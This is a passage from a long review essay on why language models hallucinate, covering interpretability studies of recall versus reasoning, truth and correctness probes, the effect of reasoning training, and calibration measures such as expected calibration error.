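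Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may rely on memorised sums or on a few narrowly used components that calculate precisely, but they can't tell which. They also warn that a low-curvature component may be part of a sophisticated mechanism. Their method therefore separates widely shared weights from narrowly used ones, a distinction that is related to the one between reasoning and memory but not identical to it.

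It doesn't separate truth from falsehood either. The removed components helped the model give correct facts and sums. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78 percent on which person runs a company, but changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city. In the sheep problem, the edited model stated a false total as fluently as the original had stated the true one. One example is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the usual process produces a false answer when the information it needs is missing.

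### Drift towards the wrong meaning

A model can also go wrong even when the prompt contains everything it needs. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) studied prompts with ambiguous words, such as "bank" in a sentence that mentions a river. An early version of the paper described two competing pathways, a fast one based on association and a slower one based on context. The current version describes the failure as a drift of the hidden state, layer by layer, towards words that often occur together in training text but don't fit the prompt.

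The method draws a map for each layer. It applies the logit lens at the position where the answer will appear and keeps the highest-scoring words as the points of the map. To measure how one word v supports another word w, it finds the prompt token most associated with v, replaces it with an unrelated token, and runs the model again:

support of v for w = p(w) with the original prompt − p(w) with the changed prompt

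If w is "money" and its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after the replacement, the support is 0.20. In the river example, the maps for Qwen3-0.6B began with words about rivers and ended with words about finance, and the model gave the financial answer.

Bhatia and colleagues compared their method's explanations with those of other methods on four models with 135 million to about 1 billion parameters. A language model graded how faithfully each explanation identified the decisive cue in the prompt and its effect. Their method averaged 0.71, causal tracing 0.59 and the logit lens alone 0.49. These scores are weak evidence about mechanisms, because the grader judged written explanations and knew the correct answer. An explanation could name the right cue and still be wrong about how the network used it.

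The maps come closer to separating true from false answers than the reasoning–memory direction does, since the researchers report that a score for how well the hidden state fits the context strongly predicts failures. But drift is a matter of degree, and this account doesn't require a switch to a confabulating mode, because the same layers can resolve "bank" to the right meaning or the wrong one. The errors are also misreadings of the prompt, so the result may not apply to invented birthplaces.

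### What a model learns when it is trained to reason

Developers often train models to write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training gives a model new reasoning abilities or teaches it when to use the ones it already has. They compared nine such "thinking models" with the base models they were trained from.

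Four of the nine models were trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. Four others were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate reasoning text written by a stronger model. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained both ways.

The researchers averaged each thinking model's hidden states within each sentence of its reasoning. They then used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction that made the base model produce that kind of step when added to its hidden state.

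Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. If both prefer the same next token, the hybrid prints it. If they disagree, the thinking model's hidden state determines the category, and the hybrid pushes the base model's hidden state in that category's direction. The base model then generates the token. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

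On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1 percent and its RL-trained version scored 95.8 percent. The hybrid scored 81.8 percent, recovering about 60 percent of the gap (20.7 of 34.7 points). When a distilled version of the same base model replaced the RL-trained one, the hybrid recovered only about 15 percent of the gap. Averaged over three mathematics tests, hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gap with RL-trained models and 11 percent with distilled ones.

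Steering only about 5 to 12 percent of the tokens was enough for the RL-trained models. Choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent in the two models the researchers checked, and using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. So the directions contain real information about how to reason, and the base models could already respond to it.

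Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation adds or changes the steps themselves. The first conclusion is better supported. As they acknowledge, the low recovery for distilled models may also mean that their method failed to find the right directions. The hybrid also relies heavily on the full thinking model, which runs alongside the base model and marks where its own output would differ.

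A learned rule about when to check or backtrack is a form of control, but it selects the kind of reasoning step and doesn't determine whether the step's content is recalled, calculated or invented. A sentence that sets a subgoal can contain a false date, and a sentence that checks a result can approve a wrong result. The study also measured accuracy only in mathematics, so it can't show whether training a model to reason reduces false statements about people or books.

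### What extended thinking changes

Extended thinking adds text to the model's context without changing its weights. The model first generates some text t, then samples its answer from p(answer | question, t) rather than p(answer | question).

The Dallas example shows why this can help. In a single pass, the network has to identify Texas early enough for later layers to find the capital. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas", the next pass can process "Texas" as a token from the first layer onwards. Each written token also adds another pass through the network, so a long calculation can be spread over several passes.

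Writing more text is less useful in Brenda Johnston's case because it brings in no outside information. It might still give the model another way to retrieve a stored fact, or make a refusal more likely. It could also do harm, because once the model has written "Portland", every later token depends on that guess. In the cosine problem, the model used the number it had invented in the next step.

Thinking therefore helps most where a model has the necessary facts but has to combine them.

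### How often reasoning models state falsehoods

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini contained early signs that better reasoning does not necessarily reduce false statements. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated on 33 percent of questions and o4-mini on 48 percent, compared with 16 percent for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59 percent compared with 47 percent. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones.

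That explanation fits the view that a gate controls whether a model answers. If the percentages refer to all questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a false answer to 37 percent of them, and o3 to only 8 percent. A more permissive gate could produce this change even if o3 recalled facts at least as well as o1. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of a chain of thought, because all three models write one. A better test would be to run a single model with the setting on and off, and count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.

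More recent tests show that current models still make errors even when they have the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes many such errors to models taking a shortcut instead of doing the reasoning that the prompt requires. In the paper's example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be at the car wash.

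Their theory treats the model as weighing two patterns learned in training, one linking short distances with walking and one linking car washes with bringing a car. Under their assumptions,

p(shortcut answer) / p(right answer) ≳ frequency of the shortcut pattern / frequency of the right pattern

If the walking pattern were nine times as common in the training text, the model would favor "walk" by at least about nine to one. The main assumption, a strong one, is that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two patterns, which comes close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive detail. Hu and colleagues say that this assumption fails where training text has taught the model how the two cues interact, and that the error may then disappear.

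They tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families with web search turned off. On one test of 500 everyday choices like the car wash, the error rates were 3.6 percent for Gemini, 8.8 percent for GPT, 16.2 percent for Claude and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek.

The other test had 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a biography that broadly fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. When the questions identified the scientists only by name, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. That range reflects differences between models as well as between settings, so it doesn't show how much reasoning helps.

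Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive facts separately. Many errors remained even where the model had answered those questions correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain all of them. For instance, a model may correctly answer that Einstein formulated special relativity and still choose him over Enrico Fermi when the description says the physicist did not formulate it. The researchers examined only the answers, not the network's internals, so the competing patterns are an interpretation. If it is right, some false answers come from how a model combines facts it can recall, and a signal that detects only whether the model recalls those facts would miss these errors.

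## Whether internal signals track truth or only recall

Researchers can test whether probes detect truth or only recall by running them on false answers that, like correct ones, come from something the model has learned. Cheang and colleagues collected such answers and concluded that hidden states mainly reflect recall. Later studies suggest that probes may instead detect the model's own evaluation of its answer.

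### False answers that come from recall

Barack Obama taught law in Chicago and began his political career there, so many texts mention him and the city together. A model that has learned this association can use "Chicago" to complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" correctly and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" incorrectly. Cheang and colleagues describe this kind of error, but they also make one in their own example of a correct use, that Obama studied in Chicago. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

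They call the false birthplace for Obama an associated hallucination because it depends on what the model has learned about him. When the model says Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, that is an unassociated hallucination, and the model might well give the same answer for another unknown name.

Cheang and colleagues used facts from Wikidata, a public database, to write 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They didn't include birthplaces, so the Obama example is only an illustration. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each prompt by greedy decoding.

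The researchers sorted the false answers using attention knockout. They blocked attention to the person's name and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after, P and Q, with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing. In an invented example, suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.60 as Obama's birthplace, "Honolulu" 0.30, and all other words together 0.10. With Obama's name blocked, the probabilities become 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and the divergence is about 0.42. For Johnston, the probability of "Portland" might fall only from 0.06 to 0.04, which gives a divergence of about 0.001.

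The cutoff was the average divergence of the model's correct answers. False answers above it counted as associated hallucinations and the rest as unassociated hallucinations. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one false answer in six was associated.

The proportion depended heavily on how famous the person was. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by how often readers view their Wikipedia pages. For the least viewed group, 94 percent of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1 percent were associated hallucinations. For the most viewed group, 34 percent were unassociated and 14 percent were associated. Someone who asks mostly about famous people would therefore see relatively more associated hallucinations.

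### The shared pathway

Cheang and colleagues then looked for Geva and colleagues' three steps of recall in all three groups of answers. They corrupted the hidden states at the person's name, blocked attention from the last token to the name over five layers at a time, and corrupted the hidden state at the last token. The interventions had similar effects at similar layers on correct answers and associated hallucinations, but much weaker effects on unassociated hallucinations.

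The hidden states also followed a similar pattern for correct answers and associated hallucinations. In the early layers of LLaMA, last-token states within each group had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means two states point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 among the correct answers and among the associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among the unassociated ones. When little information about the person reaches the last token, its state mostly reflects the wording of the question, which is the same for everyone.

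The researchers trained detectors to separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. Each test used 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples of both hallucinations and correct answers. The table gives the AUROC values for LLaMA.

| Detector | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
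| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last-token probe did about as well in Mistral, with 0.63 and 0.92. In LLaMA, page views alone gave an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated hallucinations, so one could detect most of what the probe detected without the model's hidden states. For associated hallucinations, page views and the answer's probability were no better than guessing.

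In a final experiment, Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to give its original correct answers to 1,000 others. The trained model declined 82 percent of new prompts of the unassociated kind. It declined 28 percent of the associated kind, but also 29.5 percent of the prompts it had answered correctly before, so the training did not separate associated errors from correct answers. When they instead trained the model to decline prompts that had led to associated hallucinations, it declined only 33 percent of new prompts of that kind.

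This training was fairly light, a single pass that adjusted a small set of added weights, and more training might have worked better. Still, the model learned from 1,000 examples to decline one kind of false answer but not the other. The result also fits the gate found in Claude, which seems to respond to whether a name is familiar.

### What the sorting builds in

The labels in this study depend partly on the quantity the researchers later compared. They defined associated hallucinations as false answers that change a lot when the model can't attend to the name, so we should expect attention to the name to matter for them. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard the two other interventions as independent support. I think these interventions are only partly independent. Information about a person reaches the answer mainly through attention, so corrupting the name's hidden states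 should also strongly affect any answer that depends on attention to the name.

The cutoff is also a problem because it puts every associated hallucination above the average divergence for correct answers, while many correct answers fall below that average. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below it, and the other half have the same distribution of values as the associated hallucinations. An associated hallucination would then have the higher divergence in every pair with a correct answer from the lower half, and in half of the pairs with one from the upper half. Ranking the answers by divergence alone would give an AUROC of 0.75.

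A probe could therefore score 0.69 without any information about truth, if the hidden state encodes how strongly the answer depends on the name. The attention probe scored only 0.58, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The mix of questions could also raise a probe's score. If questions about mothers led to associated hallucinations more often than questions about birth dates, a probe could score above 0.5 just by recognising the type of question.

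A score of 0.69 is above chance, but it is weak evidence that the model represents truth. A better probe might find more, so it is also weak evidence against this. The large gap between 0.69 and 0.93 is more informative. A study that mixes both kinds of false answer can get a high AUROC even if its probe mostly detects people the model has learned little about.

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) give some independent evidence that recall-related activity does not indicate that an answer is true. They sorted the features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups and labeled each group based on the text that activates it. A group labeled "Country Identification" was more active for false answers than for true ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but more active for true answers on NQ-Open, a set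 of direct factual questions. The labels are only summaries and shouldn't be over-interpreted, but the reversal doesn't depend on them.

### Confident errors

When a model produces an associated hallucination, it may or may not know the correct answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate these cases, and also separate confident errors from hesitant ones. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia and other factual questions. If a model consistently answered a question correctly when asked directly, they asked it again in other settings that might mislead it, and counted a false answer there as an error made despite knowledge. If the model consistently failed the direct question, they counted its false answer as an error from lack of knowledge.

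They tested this division by steering the hidden states towards true answers, reasoning that steering can only bring out an answer the model already has. Steering reduced errors made despite knowledge by up to 22 percent and improved the other cases by less than 8 percent. This supports the division, though not perfectly, since steering can also produce the right answer by luck.

The most worrying errors are those a model makes with high certainty despite knowing the right answer. Simhi and colleagues call this certainty misalignment and report rates from 9 to 43 percent. These errors stayed more consistent than other hallucinations when the prompt changed, so they would mostly fall outside Farquhar and colleagues' narrow definition of confabulation.

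Neither the model's familiarity with the subject nor its uncertainty reveals such errors. Simhi and colleagues found that some methods for reducing hallucinations work well on average but fail disproportionately on these errors. Probes trained on them outperformed the general methods, but by only 1 to 5 percent, so the hidden states may contain a sign of error beyond uncertainty.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found a larger advantage for probes on questions about company filings. Each of three models read an excerpt with a table and had to calculate a number, such as a percentage change. For every wrong answer and a random subset of the right ones, Wang sampled eight more answers to the same question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of two question sets, 15 to 23 percent of the confident answers were wrong. The table gives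 AUROC values for detecting those errors. The output column is the better of the model's token probabilities and its P(True) score.

| Model | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

So probes can still help when the model gives the same answer every time. They also can't be detecting the kind of recall that Cheang and colleagues studied, because the figures were in the prompt. The probe on the answer did particularly well on calculation errors and answers with the wrong sign, where the output signals were close to useless.

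But the probe did nearly as well before the model had written a word. At that point it can only detect that the model is likely to get the question wrong, perhaps because the table is long or the calculation has several steps. Including the answer added about 0.04 for two of the models and almost nothing for Llama. Most of the signal therefore seems to concern the question rather than the particular answer.

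As a control, Wang trained a probe on the hidden states of an untrained network with random weights. The probe still reached 0.625 on a smaller sample from FinQA by using surface features of the text. That sample also included hesitant answers, so 0.625 isn't an exact baseline for the table, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.5 as the baseline. It also makes Cheang and colleagues' 0.69 look like even weaker evidence that the signal tracks truth, although their short prompts would give an untrained network less to work with.

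On TAT-QA, the smaller question set, the probe's advantage over output signals was uncertain because each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors. When Wang trained probes on one set and tested them on the other, their AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and they typically did worse than the output signals on the new set. Both sets consist of numerical questions about financial reports, so a general signal of error should have transferred from one to the other.

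### Whether a truth direction carries over between tasks

If a model represented truth the same way across subjects, a probe trained to detect true statements about cities should also detect correct sums. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for correct answers agree across tasks and concluded that they do not. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of statements and concluded that truth probes depend on superficial resemblance.

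Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested when transfer works and when it fails. They gave models true and false statements, so their results concern how a model represents text it reads rather than answers it makes up. The simplest statements were of the form "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones added a negation, joined two facts, or required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Arithmetic statements had one, two or three operations. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

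A probe trained on the simple city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it consistently classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Given "Paris is not in Australia", it was presumably detecting that Paris and Australia aren't associated, which makes a plain statement false and a negated one true. In the middle layers, the probe also worked on negated statements.

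This shows that a probe can seem to detect truth when it is detecting association, and that the problem can disappear deeper in the network. Cheang and colleagues' finding about associated answers might also depend on which layer is probed, although their last-token probe read the final layer.

The probes were much less accurate on harder statements. Accuracy began to fall once the lists had three cities, and a probe trained to check two-city counts reached only 0.57 on five-city counts. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so some information about truth was present, but in a different direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations reached less than 0.65 on sums with three.

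A probe trained only on one-operation sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, also worked well on statements about cities. At layer 25, its average AUROC on the three simplest kinds of city statement was 0.96, rising to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Sums and city statements share no vocabulary, and the model presumably checks them by different steps, so a probe that detects only recall couldn't do this.

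The model can easily check both sums and statements about cities. The direction seems to work when the model has judged whether a statement is true, and to fail when checking the statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues add that length could explain part of the failure, since the harder statements were also longer. Either way, their results don't show whether the probe detects truth or the model's opinion of the statement, because the two nearly always agree on easy cases.

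*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying et al., 2026) proposes, as a compromise, that models encode truth at several levels of generality, with some directions that distinguish true from false across many kinds of statement and others that do so for only one kind. A thinking mode separate from confabulation would need a general direction that also works on the model's own answers.

### Whether probes read the model's own verdict

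Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases in which a model misjudges whether its own answer is correct. In the paper's example, a model answers 197 to 14 × 14 and, when asked whether that is correct, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. A probe on the answer should give 197 a low score if it detects truth and a high score if it detects the model's own verdict.

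Lu tested four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on questions about film actors. He sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. For each of these, he picked one right and one wrong answer, asked the model whether it believed each one, and kept the pair only if the model was fairly confident in both verdicts. He took the hidden states from the end of the answer, before the model had seen the request for a verdict.

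The conflict cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu first used the simplest kind of truth probe, the average hidden state of right answers minus the average for wrong ones, which he computed without using the model's verdicts. When he built the probe on mathematics and tested it on films, or the reverse, it tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones for all four models, with AUROC values from 0.567 to 0.874.

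He then separated the two influences:

verdict direction = average of (endorsed − rejected), over right and wrong answers

truth direction = average of (right − wrong), over endorsed and rejected answers

Each average gives equal weight to its two groups, so the verdict direction compares answers that are equally often right. On conflict cases from the other subject, the verdict direction predicted the model's verdict with AUROC values from 0.572 to 0.928, while the truth direction predicted truth with values from 0.167 to 0.441. The model rejected every right answer in these cases, so a truth direction that still partly follows the verdict must rank right answers too low. Values below 0.5 therefore don't mean that the model represents truth in reverse.

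The pattern held on two multiple-choice sets that Lu had not used to find the directions. Within a single subject, the truth direction beat chance in only one of eight tests, the one with Llama on mathematics. The answer's probability and length didn't explain the difference between the two directions.

I find this the most serious challenge to truth probes, but the choice of cases is biased against the probes. In a conflict case, by definition, the model's confident verdict is wrong. If that verdict draws on all the evidence the model has, then the evidence is misleading in these cases, and any signal based on it would tend to fail too. Lu also says that his sample doesn't show how common such conflicts are, and that he tested only linear directions and did not intervene on them.

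Even so, the result weakens the common argument that a probe must detect truth because it transfers to a new subject, since Lu's verdict direction transferred better than his truth direction. It is also unclear what the verdict reflects. It might be a check of the answer, the answer's familiarity, or a tendency to stand by whatever the model has just written.

Work at Anthropic suggests that a model may not have a single verdict on a claim. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported the company's finding that one part of Claude supplies the fact that bananas are yellow, and a different part supplies the judgement that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson compared the model to a book that names different foods as the best on different pages, so that it would be odd to ask what the book really thinks.

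If stating and judging rely on different mechanisms, a model can state a falsehood and reject it a moment later without concealing anything. A probe trained on judgements may also reveal little about how the model produced the answer. Poulis and colleagues' results also suggest different mechanisms. For simple facts, the direction that separated true from false statements when the prompt asked for a judgement was almost at right angles to the one that separated them when it didn't. But one magazine account of an example about bananas is weak evidence for a general division. Lu also found that the hidden state at the end of an answer already predicts the model's later judgement, so the two mechanisms must share some information.

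### Whether the output already contains the signal

A probe may also find something that a careful look at the model's output would have revealed. For example, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of them did. The model answered "YES" every time, yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

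This looks like hidden knowledge. But Villuri and colleagues also calculated the margin between the two possible answers:

m = logit of "YES" − logit of "NO"

The model answers "YES" whenever m is above 0, as it was for all 1,200 conclusions. But m was usually higher for the valid ones. Suppose m is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one. With the cutoff at 0, the model accepts both. With the cutoff at the fitted value of about 2.93, it accepts only the valid one. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mostly for the same reason.

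The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887, so the probe added only 0.076. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe reached 0.989 and the margin 0.980. The output therefore contained nearly all the information, at least in these tests.

Villuri and colleagues found that a probe had a larger advantage when they asked the small model about short paths through a grid. The probe reached 0.704, against 0.587 for the margin. On longer paths, which the model couldn't follow, neither did much better than guessing. A probe seems to add most when the model has partly solved the problem.

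When models wrote their own conclusions, the visible text was an even better guide to correctness. Ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted whether a 4-billion-parameter model was correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The model's wrong conclusions were often fragments, so a reader could have spotted them. Larger models rarely fail so visibly, and all these tasks were artificial, but studies of truth probes should still compare them with predictions from the visible text.

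A misplaced cutoff can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, though. Their measure K depends only on how a score ranks the answers to one question, and moving a cutoff doesn't change that ranking.

A probe can also predict a model's errors without reading anything specific to that model. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so one model's hidden states might predict another's errors just by indicating that a question is difficult. To rule this out, a study has to look at questions on which models disagree. Ashuach and colleagues (2026) did so in *Masked by Consensus*, and Lu cites their work as evidence that a model's own states contain extra information about its correctness, but only in some domains. That result would be hard to explain if probes detected only difficulty, or if a single error signal worked in every domain.

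### The case for truth probes

Defenders of truth probes can concede much of this. They don't need to claim that a hidden state guarantees truth, and a probe can be useful even if it has to be retrained for each task. Their best evidence is still Gekhman and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers to the same question. Neither the fame of the subject nor the difficulty of the question can explain that result.

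They can also object that Cheang and colleagues' probe read the last token at the final layer, while Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the exact answer tokens. Poor transfer may also reflect narrow training. Liu and colleagues (2024), whose work Poulis and colleagues cite, found that truth probes trained on a single task fail on others, but that transfer improves after training on more than 40 varied datasets. A probe trained on one task can easily learn features that correlate with truth only in that task.

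This reply rebuts the claim that probes detect only familiarity with the subject, but it doesn't rebut a narrower version of the recall view. A model may have learned that Obama was born in Honolulu as a specific fact, separate from its looser association between Obama and Chicago. A probe that detected recall of the specific fact would rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago" without tracking truth. The same probe would also give a popular myth a high score, because the model has learned the myth just as specifically.

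### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could separate these possibilities with four sentences about Obama. Two true sentences state that he was born in Honolulu and that he taught law in Chicago. Swapping the cities gives two false ones. All four are about the same person, each city appears in one true sentence and one false one, and Obama is associated with both cities. A probe that responds only to the person, the city or the association between them would therefore score 0.5.

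The experiment would need many sets like this, covering many people and kinds of fact, and the model itself would have to produce the answers, by sampling if necessary. The researchers would train the probe on some kinds of fact and test it on others. They would also compare the probe with the model's output probabilities, with its verdict on each answer, and with a probe on another model's hidden states. To avoid the problem with Lu's conflict cases, they should include answers on which the model's verdict is close to 50 percent, as well as those on which it is confidently wrong.

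They would then repeat the test on widely repeated myths for which the model has also seen the correction. A probe that tracks specific recall would score the myth above the correction whenever the myth was more familiar. A probe that tracks the model's verdict would give the higher score to whichever statement the model endorsed. If the probe scored the correction higher even when the model repeated and endorsed the myth, it would be hard to describe the signal as anything but an imperfect representation of truth.

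A successful probe would show that the signal can be read from the model's hidden state, but researchers would still have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it. If the model answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born, they could shift its hidden state away from the probe's "false" side. If the model then answered "Honolulu" but still said that Obama taught law in Chicago, the signal would be affecting the answer as a sign of truth should.

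## What calibration shows about fabrication

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, but researchers can measure calibration from the model's answers and the confidence assigned to each. If the confidence varies from answer to answer and matches how often the model is right, the computation must contain some information about its own reliability. Research on calibration has also produced a mathematical argument that a well-calibrated model will state some falsehoods, even without a separate process for making things up.

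### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 answers.

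| Answers in group | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × n / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.09, so the model's confidence is off by an average of nine percentage points.

A low ECE doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The model in the table is right 62.5 percent of the time. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.625, its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC would be 0.5. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes the same point with the example of a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day. Calibration is evidence of internal information only when the confidence varies between answers.

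### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave the letters well-calibrated probabilities. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing that option.

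Open questions have no lettered options, so the researchers asked the model whether a proposed answer was true and used P(True), as Gekhman and colleagues later did. Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5, but including 20 worked examples improved calibration. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

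Kadavath and colleagues also defined P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict the share that were correct, using an added output. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of task.

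| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions well, so some information about reliability carried over from one task to another. But its values on new kinds of task were often badly calibrated and mostly too low. P(IK) also rose when the researchers added a relevant source text or a useful hint to the prompt, so it wasn't responding only to how famous the subject was.

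Plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. Calibration could still improve greatly from one generation to the next. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that among answers to medical exam questions that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93 percent were right, compared with 55 percent for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

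Later training can distort a model's confidence without destroying the information behind it. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning, but that dividing every logit by a temperature of 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this on three different tests. Suppose a model has two options and a logit gap of 5, which gives the first option a probability of 0.993. Dividing by 2.5 reduces the gap to 2 and the probability to 0.881, but the first option still ranks highest.

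Other correction methods have had similar success with newer models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to 7.0 percent by using a small pretrained model to correct its confidence. But this doesn't show that GPT-4o's probabilities could separate right answers from wrong ones, because giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy would also lower ECE.

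### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice tests leave out the case that matters most here, in which a model writes its own answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but have different token probabilities, so neither probability gives the model's confidence that the answer is Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) solved this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and using the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. If the model is calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70 percent of the questions where its confidence is 0.7.

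More than 650 tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than others.

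Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral-7B and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the answers that raters preferred. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a DPO-trained model had the worst calibration of the four models it compared.

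A chain of thought worsened calibration on mathematics. It made some models overconfident, but base models became underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the 50 samples because the rest were scattered among many wrong answers. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

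Nakkiran and colleagues explain the pattern by what training can easily improve. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a set of questions but right only 60 percent of the time. Treating each answer as simply right or wrong, its average loss is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If it lowered its confidence to 0.6, the loss would fall to about 0.673. They prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss. They then argue, with only partial proofs, that pretraining makes any such improvement that the network can easily learn.

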